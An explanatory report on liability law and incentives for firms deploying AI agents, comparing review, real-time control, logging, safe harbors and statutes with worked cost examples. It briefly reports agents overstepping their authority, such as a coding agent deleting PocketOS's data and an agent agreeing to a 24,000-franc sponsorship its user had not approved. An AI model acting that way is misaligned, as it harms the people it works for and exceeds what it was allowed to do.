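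According to the Future of Life Institute's (2026) summary, its strict liability bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill with separate liability rules for developers and deployers, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations." Such provisions keep liability where the legislature put it, but they may also prevent sensible contracts in which a deployer that can supervise cheaply agrees to bear the cost of failing to do so.

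### The SAFE AI Act draft and other federal proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They add that most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released the text on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

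If enacted in that form, the provision would push developers toward blocks and more reliable models, which are the safeguards they can install. Deployers would keep some incentive to supervise if a developer could recover damages from a deployer that had supervised badly, or if the contract included an indemnity. Otherwise, deployers would have less reason to pay approvers, and De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that this weaker incentive would matter most for agents that still make many errors.

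The word "unintended" in that description would presumably spare a developer whose customer had told the agent to cause the harm, but it leaves room for argument about vague instructions, such as an order to clean up a server. "Third parties" probably excludes the customer who runs the agent. In the PocketOS case, the renters who arrived to find no booking seem to be third parties, while the company's own rebuilding costs seem to be a matter for its contracts.

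State law would remain important. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the proposal as a floor that states may build on, so AB 316 could still apply alongside it.

Other proposals would divide liability differently. The Hawley-Murphy bill, which covers operators as well as developers, would add criminal liability for hacking incidents, as Graham reported. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, must be reintroduced.

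### Tracing who pays at the margin

The firm with an incentive to add a safeguard is the one that would pay for one more error, which may not be the firm that pays most of the bill. In the running example, suppose victims can sue only the deployer, which has to pay for half the harm. It owes $1,000,000 a year without safeguards and would owe $200,000 with control. If the developer has promised to cover the first $100,000 each year, control reduces the deployer's bill from $900,000 to $100,000. That saves it $800,000, the same as without the indemnity, so the indemnity lowers its costs without changing its incentive. If the developer had instead promised to cover everything up to $1,000,000, control would save the deployer nothing and the developer $800,000.

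The following steps trace the payment for any pair of firms.

1. Choose one kind of error and one victim. List the firms that the victim could sue and estimate how much each would pay if the error happened once more. Use the law now in force, and calculate separately for bills that may pass.
2. Follow the money through the contracts. Apply indemnities, caps and deductibles in the order in which they take effect, and check whether earlier errors would already have used up a cap.
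3. Check that each firm could pay. If one could not, find out whether the loss would pass to another firm or stay with the victim.
4. Repeat the calculation with the safeguard in place. Include any liability that the firm would take on by supervising, and any indemnity that it would lose by switching a control off.
5. Compare each firm's saving with what the safeguard would cost it. If the firm that saves money cannot install the safeguard, find out whether it could pay the other firm to do so and verify the result.

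## Deciding what to record when records can be used in court

How much a firm pays for one more error also depends on what the victim can prove, and much of the proof is in the firm's own files. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* reports that both sides in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit over a user's suicide, rely on the company's safety testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI cut the planned evaluation of its GPT-4o model from months to a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and cited its published safety results.

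A deployer's logs can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose a reviewer notes in March that an agent paid an invoice twice. If the firm fixes the cause in April, the note is evidence of care, but if the firm does nothing and the agent pays another invoice twice in June, the note is evidence that the firm knew about the danger.

### When finding an error raises the chance of paying for it

Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that making a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from looking for those crimes. Monitoring deters some crimes, which lowers the fines the company expects. But it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the remaining crimes, because the company may report them or investigators may obtain its records. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by not monitoring.

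Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give a numerical example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one case in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the authorities detect half of the cases, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Larger fines widen this gap and give the company more reason not to monitor.

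Arlen and Kraakman distinguish such "policing" from preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder without making the company more likely to pay for the wrongdoing that still occurs. Most real-time control is preventive, since a payment blocked before it goes out has no victim. Review is mostly policing. Fear of punishment does not deter an AI agent as it might an employee, but review still reduces harm by catching errors early, and it produces evidence of the harm that remains.

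Review may raise the share of harm that the firm pays for, because the firm tells some victims what it found and others obtain its reports in court. The next table adds this effect to the running example under strict liability. It omits the option of buying both safeguards, which is never the firm's cheapest choice here.

| Share paid without review | Share paid with review | Firm's cost with neither | With review alone | With control alone | The firm buys | Cost to society |
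|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | $600,000 | $510,000 | $720,000 | Review | $1,350,000 |
| 30% | 40% | $600,000 | $630,000 | $720,000 | Nothing | $2,000,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $800,000 | Review | $1,350,000 |
| 50% | 60% | $1,000,000 | $870,000 | $800,000 | Control | $1,000,000 |

The firm gives up review in both cases, but what it does instead depends on the share it was already paying. At 30% it buys nothing in its place, which leaves society $650,000 worse off, while at 50% it switches to control, which leaves society $350,000 better off.

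A legislator can bring review back by raising damages only if review reduces harm enough to outweigh the rise in the share of harm the firm pays for. Review in the example leaves three fifths of the harm, so a firm that would pay for 30% of the harm without review breaks even if it pays for 50% with review. Above 50%, even free review would increase the firm's bill, and higher damages would make that increase larger.

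The effect is small when victims already know what happened. The renters who found no booking at the counter knew something was wrong without seeing PocketOS's logs. But customers whom an agent overcharges by $3 a month may never notice unless the firm tells them. Review is most useful for finding slow, inconspicuous errors like these, but a firm also has the most to lose by looking for them.

### Lower penalties for firms that investigate and report

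Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high penalty that the law reduces for firms that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced penalty should still equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that even a diligent firm's expected penalty equals the harm it causes.

In the running example, suppose a firm pays for 40% of the harm if it reviews and 30% if it does not. A firm that reviews should owe 2.5 times the harm in each successful case, so that it pays for all the harm on average. If it uses both control and review, its total cost is then $990,000, the same as society's. But if a firm without review owed the same multiple, its total cost with control alone would be $900,000. For review to be worthwhile, firms without it would have to owe more than 3.25 times the harm.

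Regulators can vary fines in this way more easily than courts can vary compensation, which normally equals the victim's loss. The closest equivalent in private lawsuits is punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. The United States Sentencing Guidelines have reduced fines for companies with compliance programs since 1991, though Arlen and Kraakman thought the reductions were badly designed.

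A negligence rule can also solve the problem, because a firm that reviews as carefully as the law requires does not pay for the errors it uncovers. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favor strict liability for prevention and a duty of care for policing. They wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, but they expect the general analysis to apply to accidents with some changes.

The law can also bar plaintiffs and prosecutors from using what a firm finds. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states protected companies' environmental audits in some form. The legal scholar David Dana objected that such protection shifts money from prevention to auditing, which he considered less effective. Arlen and Kraakman agreed that it shifts money but welcomed the shift because they thought companies audited too little.

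Either side could be right, given the figures in the table. If protection kept the share from rising, the firm that pays for 30% would go from buying nothing to buying review, as Arlen and Kraakman hoped, and the firm that pays for 50% would go from control to review, as Dana feared. A legislator should therefore find out what firms would buy without a privilege for audits of AI agents before supporting one.

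### Testing for unknown risks

A firm also has to decide how hard to look for dangers before anything goes wrong, which Shavell analyzed in a 1992 article, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Strict liability gives a firm the right incentive to learn about a risk, because the firm bears both the cost of learning and the harm that learning could prevent. Under negligence, the incentive depends on whether courts judge only how the firm used the information it had, or also whether it should have found out more.

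Suppose an agent has a one-in-four chance of having a flaw that would cause $200,000 of harm. A $10,000 test would reveal the flaw and a $60,000 repair would remove it. Repairing the agent without testing is not worthwhile, since it costs $60,000 and prevents $50,000 of expected harm. Testing first costs $25,000 on average ($10,000 plus a quarter of $60,000) and prevents the same $50,000, so the firm ought to test.

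| Rule | Firm's expected cost without the test | With the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, judged on what the firm knew | $0 | $25,000 | No |
| Negligence, judged on what it should have known | $50,000 | $25,000 | Yes |

If courts consider only what a firm knew, ignorance of a flaw is a defense, because a firm that has not tested for the flaw has no reason to repair it. Once the firm finds the flaw, it must either pay to repair it or be negligent.

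Ramakrishnan is less optimistic about strict liability. He argues that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage frontier AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since test results can help victims prove that a model caused their harm and that the developer knew of the danger. Proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault but must still prove causation, so evidence of causation becomes even more costly to the developer.

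The disagreement comes from the table's assumption that the firm pays for all the harm it causes. If victims could prove causation for only 30% of that harm, a strictly liable firm without the test would expect to pay $15,000, so it would not spend $25,000 to avoid that liability.

Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to how developers release their models. If a hacker uses a model through the developer's own service, the service's logs may help victims prove which model the hacker used. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to run, victims may never find out. Because victims must prove causation, developers have a reason to publish their models, even though published models are harder to control. Under negligence, developers also have to worry that a jury will find publishing the model careless, but under strict liability they don't, because victims don't have to prove carelessness.

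He suggests several changes that legislatures could consider:

- Developers that fail to look for and disclose harmful incidents would pay more than the victim's loss.
- Developers that fail to hire independent investigators would pay similar penalties, and after a catastrophe their directors and officers could be personally liable.
- Developers would face penalties if they caused a catastrophe by leaving out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used.

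Under the first two, developers stand to lose more if they don't investigate, as they do under Arlen and Kraakman's higher penalty. Ramakrishnan doubts these would be enough, because no penalty can deter a developer from risking harm far larger than its assets. He wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' investigations in advance.

He offers reasoning and examples from other industries, such as toxic chemicals, rather than measurements of how much testing AI developers avoid. OpenAI's defense in *Raine* suggests that testing can help a defendant. Developers are probably most likely to avoid tests that a jury would not expect them to run, since skipping those tests would not hurt them in court. Statutory duties to report incidents can also change developers' incentives.

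### How lawyers limited reports on cyberattacks

The best evidence of how firms respond to this pressure comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They also sent participants a summary of their findings and asked for corrections.

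None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach. About half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about three quarters of cases before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, but in at most about a quarter since. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

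When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely, and one tried to keep out all adjectives and adverbs. Several objected to written recommendations. One explained that a client might carry out three of nine recommendations and then suffer a second attack that one of the other six would have stopped.

Many of the lawyers thought investigators could give their advice orally. Investigators replied that oral advice is lost when staff leave, and that a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is too long to read out. Without a written report, computer staff also lack a document they could use to ask for a bigger security budget. Some lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company had defended itself well, so incidents that reflected badly on the company, which had the most to teach, were the least likely to be written up.

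The lawyers had much less effect on work done before an attack. They sometimes toned down alarming risk assessments, but most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought preventing attacks was worth far more to a company than keeping its assessments out of court. The researchers caution that interviews cannot show how common each practice is or exactly what causes it. Lawyers who specialized in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to oppose reports, so a different mix of lawyers might have given different proportions.

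These companies kept investigating because they needed to get their systems running again, though Arlen's model might suggest they would stop. But they wrote less down. Firms that run agents may do the same, which would hurt their ability to prevent future errors more than their ability to reverse the latest one, because a firm that restores its data without recording what went wrong may never fix the cause.

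### Repairs, privilege and missing logs

A firm might hesitate to fix an agent after an accident because the fix looks like an admission that the old version was unsafe. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 reduces this worry in American federal courts by generally preventing plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. Plaintiffs may still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

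If a customer sued Railway over the PocketOS deletion, this rule would generally stop the customer from citing the later extension of the 48-hour window as proof of negligence. It would not cover the delay Railway already had on dashboard deletions. It may not cover an internal report either, since, as Schwarcz and colleagues point out, such a report may recommend measures the firm never took.

Lawyers also try to protect reports with two legal rules. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to outside specialists whose help the lawyer needs, as Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* explains. The second protects documents a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

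Neither protection is dependable for a technical investigation. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), a federal court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to hand over a report on a cyberattack. According to Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, the court found that the firm had really wanted the investigators' cybersecurity expertise, not help with legal advice. *Privilege Under Pressure*, by the blogger Dissent (2025), relays the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with forensic investigators.

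Trying to secure privilege can also make an investigation worse. Some lawyers bring in a new forensic firm after each breach to show that its work is for the lawsuit, so the firm has to learn the client's systems while investigating the attack. An agent's ordinary logs are even less likely to be privileged than the forensic firm's work, because the company keeps them to run its business. Privilege also protects only what people told their lawyers, so a victim can still ask what the agent did.

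Deleting the logs is riskier. Once a firm can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets a court act if a party loses irreplaceable electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them. If the loss hurts the other side, the court may order measures to make up for the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the records, the court may tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to that party, or decide the case against it. State rules vary, and some are stricter about careless loss.

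Rule 37(e) generally does not punish a firm that never logged its agent's actions, because it applies to records that once existed. A firm that fears its logs would be used against it may therefore prefer not to create them. If victims could prove fault in 40% of disputes with complete logs but only 25% without them, the firm would lose more often by logging. If courts presumed fault whenever logs were missing, and the firm could rebut that presumption in only 20% of disputes, it would lose 80% of disputes without logs and would have a strong reason to keep them.

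*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes making logging part of the standard of care for developers. Courts would use the log of exchanges between user and agent to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. A log could show whether he had ever approved spending that much, which would help a court divide the loss between him and the developer.

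This gives each firm a reason to keep logs even when the victim is certain to win. If a deployer can use a log to show that it had limited the agent to small payments, it may be able to recover damages from the developer whose software ignored the limit. Without the log, the deployer may have to pay them alone.

### Disclosure under the EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to a presumption of fault. A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective, though the defendant may try to prove otherwise.

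A developer therefore gains little by withholding an embarrassing test report that it already has. The effect on a developer that never ran the test is less clear, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The directive may partly address this by helping victims who face excessive technical difficulty. If a developer has no logs, a court may accept a likely defect in place of a proven one, and the developer would have nothing to rebut it with.

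The presumption concerns the defect, so the claimant may still have to prove causation. It also does not help a business with a purely commercial loss, which the directive does not cover. A developer that sells only to businesses should look instead at national rules on evidence and any log-inspection rights in its customers' contracts.

### Signs that review has become paperwork

Rules that reward review can produce reports that nobody uses. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about whether internal compliance programs work, so giving companies credit for having one encourages "largely cosmetic" programs that reduce liability without reducing misconduct. Its survey of earlier studies suggests that many organizations have cosmetic programs. This is a serious objection to Arlen and Kraakman's remedy, which works only if someone can judge the quality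 of a firm's monitoring.

A firm can check its own review more easily than a court can. The most direct way is to plant known errors in the material reviewers see, as Anthropic's research vendor did with dangerous commands, and count how many they find. If reviewers miss some errors, the 40% saving in the running example falls in proportion to the share they miss. Review on its own is still worth $150,000 if reviewers notice more than about 19% of errors. If the firm already has real-time control, they must notice about 94% for review to be worth that much.

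Other signs appear in the reports. If reviews never lead to a changed permission, a repaired filter or a refund, they are probably finding little, or nobody is acting on them. The same finding month after month suggests that nobody is acting, as do unread warnings, like the emails at Knight Capital before its 2012 losses. It is also a bad sign if reviewers see only the agent's own summaries or sign off on hundreds of actions in a few minutes.

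A firm is keeping records mainly for its defense if lawyers see every report before the engineers do, or if detailed reports exist only for incidents the firm handled well.

### Records that help with both safety and defense

The most useful records help engineers prevent the next error and help the firm explain the last one.

| Record | Use for safety | Use in court |
|---|---|---|
| Each action, with the instruction, the agent's permissions and any human approval | Finding and reversing errors | Showing what the firm authorized and whose safeguard failed |
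| Blocked actions and false stops | Adjusting the filter | Showing what a stricter control would have cost |
| Each finding, with a decision, a reason and a date | Making sure someone fixes the cause | Showing that the firm weighed the danger |
| Results of planted errors and practice restorations | Finding out whether review and rollback work | Showing that the safeguards were more than paperwork |

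A list of recommendations without decisions is the most dangerous document for a defendant, because a plaintiff can pick out any recommendation the firm ignored. A firm can address this by recording its decision on each recommendation and the reason for any refusal. For example, the firm with the 89% automatic check could note that review would cost more than the harm it would prevent. That note supports its defense under negligence. Under strict liability, the firm would still have to compensate victims, but the note might help it resist punitive damages.

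If the firm cannot fix a serious flaw at once, it should limit the agent in the meantime, for instance by removing its access to payments, and record when it did so. Otherwise the report of the flaw also shows when the firm began knowingly running the risk.

The technical account of an incident should stick to what happened, why, and what the firm will change. Guesses about blame do little for safety, and a plaintiff could quote them. Lawyers' advice about who might sue, and for how much, belongs in a separate document, where privilege is more likely to protect it.

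Before any dispute arises, the firm should also decide how long to keep logs. They need to be kept for longer than errors usually take to surface, so a month is too short for an agent that sets annual subscription prices. Logs can contain customers' personal data and passwords, which is a reason to restrict access and not keep everything forever. Routine deletion is much easier to defend than deletion after a complaint, provided someone is responsible for suspending it as soon as a lawsuit looks likely.

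## Reading what a safe harbor or statute asks for

Good records may help a firm persuade a court that it was careful. Some statutes go further and provide a safe harbor, which reduces or eliminates damages for any firm that keeps certain records or takes certain precautions. A firm qualifies by meeting the condition, whether or not doing so prevents harm.

### Firms buy what the safe harbor names

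Suppose the firm in the running example pays for all the harm its agents cause, and a legislature then cuts the damages of any firm that documents its reviews. Let *c* be the share of damages that such a firm still owes. With review alone, its yearly cost in dollars is

150,000 + 1,200,000*c*,

and with both safeguards it is

750,000 + 240,000*c*.

Adding control to review costs $600,000 and saves the firm $960,000*c* in damages, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is above 0.625. If the cut exceeds 37.5%, review alone is cheapest. Control without documented review earns no cut, so it always costs the firm $1,000,000.

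| Cut in damages for documented review | Firm's cost with both | With review alone | The firm buys | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $990,000 | $1,350,000 | Both | $990,000 |
| 25% | $930,000 | $1,050,000 | Both | $990,000 |
| 50% | $870,000 | $750,000 | Review | $1,350,000 |
| 100% (full immunity) | $750,000 | $150,000 | Review | $1,350,000 |

With full immunity, the firm does everything the legislature asked, but society is $360,000 a year worse off. The firm also has almost no reason to limit its activity, since each task costs it $0.15 and society $1.35. The 37.5% threshold is the same under negligence if courts hold a firm without control liable only for the $960,000 of harm that control would have prevented.

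A much smaller cut can lead a firm to choose review over control when it pays for only part of the harm. A firm that pays for 60% of the harm would normally buy control alone, for $840,000. Review alone would cost it $150,000 plus $720,000*c*, which is less than $840,000 once the cut exceeds about 4%.

The same safe harbor helps when liability is too weak to make the firm buy any safeguards. A firm that pays for 15% of the harm expects to owe $300,000 without safeguards, so it will buy a $150,000 review in exchange for full immunity, and society saves $650,000. If the firm pays for less than 7.5% of the harm, it expects to owe less than $150,000 and won't buy the review.

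If the legislature instead requires working control, any cut above 6.25% leads the firm that pays for all the harm to buy control and drop review. Society then bears $1,000,000, only $10,000 more than the minimum. The loss is this small because the example assumes fast errors and effective control. For slow, reversible errors, a safe harbor for control could be more wasteful than one for review.

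If using both safeguards gave firms full immunity, every firm that pays for more than half of the harm would buy both. Without a safe harbor, only firms that pay for more than 93.75% of the harm do so. But under full immunity, victims would bear the remaining $240,000 of harm.

### What existing provisions reward

| Provision | Condition | What it mainly rewards | Benefit | Status in December 2026 |
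|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada data security law | Encrypt personal data that leaves the firm's systems, or meet the payment card industry's standard | Blocking | No damages for a data breach | In force |
| Texas AI act | Discover the violation through testing, feedback or a qualifying review | Testing | No civil penalty | In force |
| California SB 813 | Pass audits by a private body | Testing | Defense to injury and property claims | Proposed in 2025 |
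| Ohio cybersecurity law | Follow a written program based on a recognized framework | Documentation, with some controls | Defense to tort claims over a data breach | In force |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish an AI product's specifications and known failures | Documentation | Immunity for errors in professional use | Bill in committee |
| Oklahoma breach law | Use reasonable safeguards and notify people of breaches | Reporting, with some controls | No civil penalties, and a defense to claims under the law | In force |

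The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025). It bans a short list of practices, such as deploying AI with the aim of encouraging suicide or with intent to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general can seek penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that cannot be cured.

A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through testing, including deliberate attacks on its own system, or through feedback from other people. Discovery through internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company does not have to fix the problem to use this defense, but a separate provision gives it 60 days to cure a violation and change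 its policies before the attorney general can sue.

The act gives companies a reason to test and to keep dated results, but it should have little effect on how they guard against ordinary agent errors. The bans that apply to private companies mostly require intent, which a mistaken payment lacks. The defense also covers only penalties owed to the state, not damages owed to victims. In the running example, *c* would therefore stay at 1.

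The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, known as the RISE Act, would directly affect damages by giving AI developers immunity for errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would need to have published the instructions that shape the product's behavior and a model card describing its training data, tests and limits. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures.

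Suppose a developer learns that its agent sometimes emails a client's files to the wrong person. Under the bill, the developer could normally keep its immunity by publishing that fact within 30 days, even if it didn't block any emails. Recklessness would end the immunity, so a developer could not safely ignore a serious flaw. But the 30 days start when the developer discovers the failure, which gives it less reason to look for failures.

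Publication could still lead to better controls, because the professional remains liable and De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that professionals will pay more for a product they can see is safer. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as in committee, so it faces the same January 3, 2027, deadline as the other federal bills.

California's SB 813 would rely on auditors instead. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the May 2025 version of the bill, under which the attorney general would license private organizations to certify developers that pass audits of serious risks, such as cyberattacks. A certified developer would gain a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. Whether the bill would favor real-time control depends on how the auditors test developers, since they could try to get past a developer's automatic blocks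 or only read its policies.

Ohio's law, in force since November 2018, is the best-known model. To use the defense in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The program must contain technical and physical safeguards, so written policies alone are not enough. A company may scale the program to its size, resources and the sensitivity of its data, and it has a year to adapt when a framework changes.

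The law covers only breaches in which someone gains unauthorized access to personal data and acquires it. PocketOS's deletion would not qualify, because nobody took the data. The law might apply if an agent let an outsider copy customer records, so the agent's deployer would have more reason to write and follow a program for leaks than for deletions.

Other states offer smaller rewards or set different conditions. According to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), Connecticut protects qualifying companies only from punitive damages, and Texas does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick* reports that Connecticut chose the narrower protection after trial lawyers objected to a full defense. Since ordinary damages stay the same, *c* stays close to 1 and the firm keeps most of its reason to prevent harm. Tennessee and Nebraska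 bar class actions over cybersecurity incidents unless the company was grossly negligent or worse, even if it has no cybersecurity program. These laws lower the share of harm the company pays for without rewarding any particular safeguard.

Colorado has dropped its safe harbor. Its 2024 AI act included one for companies that followed frameworks from NIST or the International Organization for Standardization, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement without the safe harbor. A company that had built a program only to earn the defense would have lost the defense before it could use it. Goodwin (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*,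 expects businesses to keep using such frameworks to show reasonable care.

### Evidence from encryption and data breaches

Many American states require companies to tell customers about a data breach but exempt breaches of encrypted data. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied what happened when hospitals adopted encryption software. A simple comparison would be distorted if a hospital's decision to encrypt reflected how attractive its data was to thieves, so they relied on the exemptions, which gave hospitals an outside reason to encrypt. As a check, they looked for a similar rise in adoption in states whose exemptions did not apply to hospitals and found none.

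Hospitals that encrypted their data did not have fewer publicized data losses, and losses from internal fraud and missing equipment became more likely. Miller and Tucker speculate that once the data was encrypted, hospitals controlled internal access less carefully and employees took less care of their computers. In one 2006 case, a thief took a nurse's laptop that held the details of 28,400 patients, along with the username and password, which the nurse had kept with it.

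This is the closest available evidence for the prediction that firms buy the precautions a safe harbor lists, and it suggests they may neglect those the safe harbor leaves out. The study covers only losses that became public between 2005 and 2008, and the survey data it uses show whether a hospital used encryption, not how widely. Losing encrypted data can be harmless, so the number of losses may overstate the damage.

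Encryption is closer to control than to review, because it can stop a thief from reading the data. A safe harbor for blocking can therefore also fail if the block covers one route and people stop watching the others. A deployer that earned immunity by limiting an agent's payments might become careless about the messages the agent sends.

There is much less evidence about Ohio's law. *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) discusses it, but its survey covered organizations in Indiana. Lawyers expected some companies to ignore such laws because qualifying was too burdensome, according to a news report relayed in *As States Offer Data Breach ‘Safe Harbors,’ Not All Companies Are Receptive* (Dissent, 2021). It remains unclear whether Ohio's companies bought more security or only documented what they already had.

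Research on mandatory security programs gives a rough idea of what to expect. *What Work?*, a 2021 dissertation by Grindal, compares reported breaches before and after four American interventions. Three had no visible effect, but there were about 27 fewer breaches in the year after New York's financial regulator imposed cybersecurity rules. Grindal thinks differences in scope, content and penalties may explain the contrast, but four cases are too few to show which of these mattered. These were requirements backed by penalties, so a voluntary program that earns a firm a legal defense may do less.

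### Duties that bring no immunity

Most AI statutes require particular safeguards and penalize firms that lack them, but offer no reduction in damages. These requirements and penalties can affect a firm's budget as strongly as a reduction in damages would.

| Law | Requirement | Main effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 12 | Automatic logs | Review | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, article 14 | A design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system | Control | December 2027 |
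| EU AI Act, article 72 | Collection and analysis of performance data after sale | Review | December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations, and human review on request | Review | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days | Documentation and reporting | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Documentation and reporting | January 1, 2027 |
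| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Documentation, reporting and outside checks | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The three EU articles apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. They were due to take effect for these systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, puts the delay at 16 months, which moves the date to December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has a later date. A coding agent like the one PocketOS used would not normally count as high-risk.

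Article 14 is the only one of the three that directly requires real-time control. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret and disregard its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. A stop button would not have helped in a deletion that took nine seconds. A developer could meet the literal stop requirement with a button that nobody could press in time, although the article also requires oversight to be effective and to match the system's risks and autonomy.

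Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and support monitoring after sale, and Article 72 requires the developer to analyze the data it collects. These duties may lead a developer that already has good automatic blocks to add a review it would not otherwise conduct. In the running example, that review would be barely worth its cost, and only if the logs led to repairs or refunds.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A deployer must give notice before using such a system. If someone gets an adverse result, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review as far as is commercially reasonable. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

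The required human review comes after the decision, so the law mainly favors after-the-fact review. It also sets unusually careful standards for that review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. Each request costs money, so the deployer also has a small incentive to make fewer wrong decisions.

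One exemption instead pushes companies toward human control in advance. The law does not cover a system that only organizes information for a person, without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A company could escape the duties by having someone make each decision from the underlying documents, though that much human work may defeat the purpose of using an agent.

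The starting date in the table is not certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law. LawFuel reports that a court stay on enforcement also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court decides a motion that xAI will file once the state has finished its rules.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to large developers of frontier models, not to the businesses that deploy agents. California's SB 53 mainly targets catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. An agent's mistake that sends $40,000 to the wrong account is far below that threshold.

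These laws reward the developers they cover more directly for writing and reporting than for blocking an agent's actions. California lets a developer write its own framework but can fine it up to $1 million for breaking it, which gives the developer a reason to promise only what it is sure to do. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster. Audits could counter this incentive if auditors examined both whether the developer follows its framework and whether its safeguards work.

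Reporting duties may also improve safeguards if customers leave after bad news, but the evidence on data breaches is mixed. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no evidence that a large breach reduced an American retailer's revenue, but *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that firms had significantly fewer breaches after states adopted notification laws. Breaches could fall even without lost sales, because reporting one is itself costly and embarrassing. A developer that reports an incident to a state office but not to its customers may feel less of that pressure.

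### When breaking or following a statute decides a lawsuit

A statute can also affect the damages a firm pays under ordinary tort law. Under the doctrine of negligence *per se*, a court treats an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence, without asking whether the precaution was worth its cost. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied this doctrine to a man who had driven a buggy at night without the required lights. The court still required the missing lights to have contributed to the collision.

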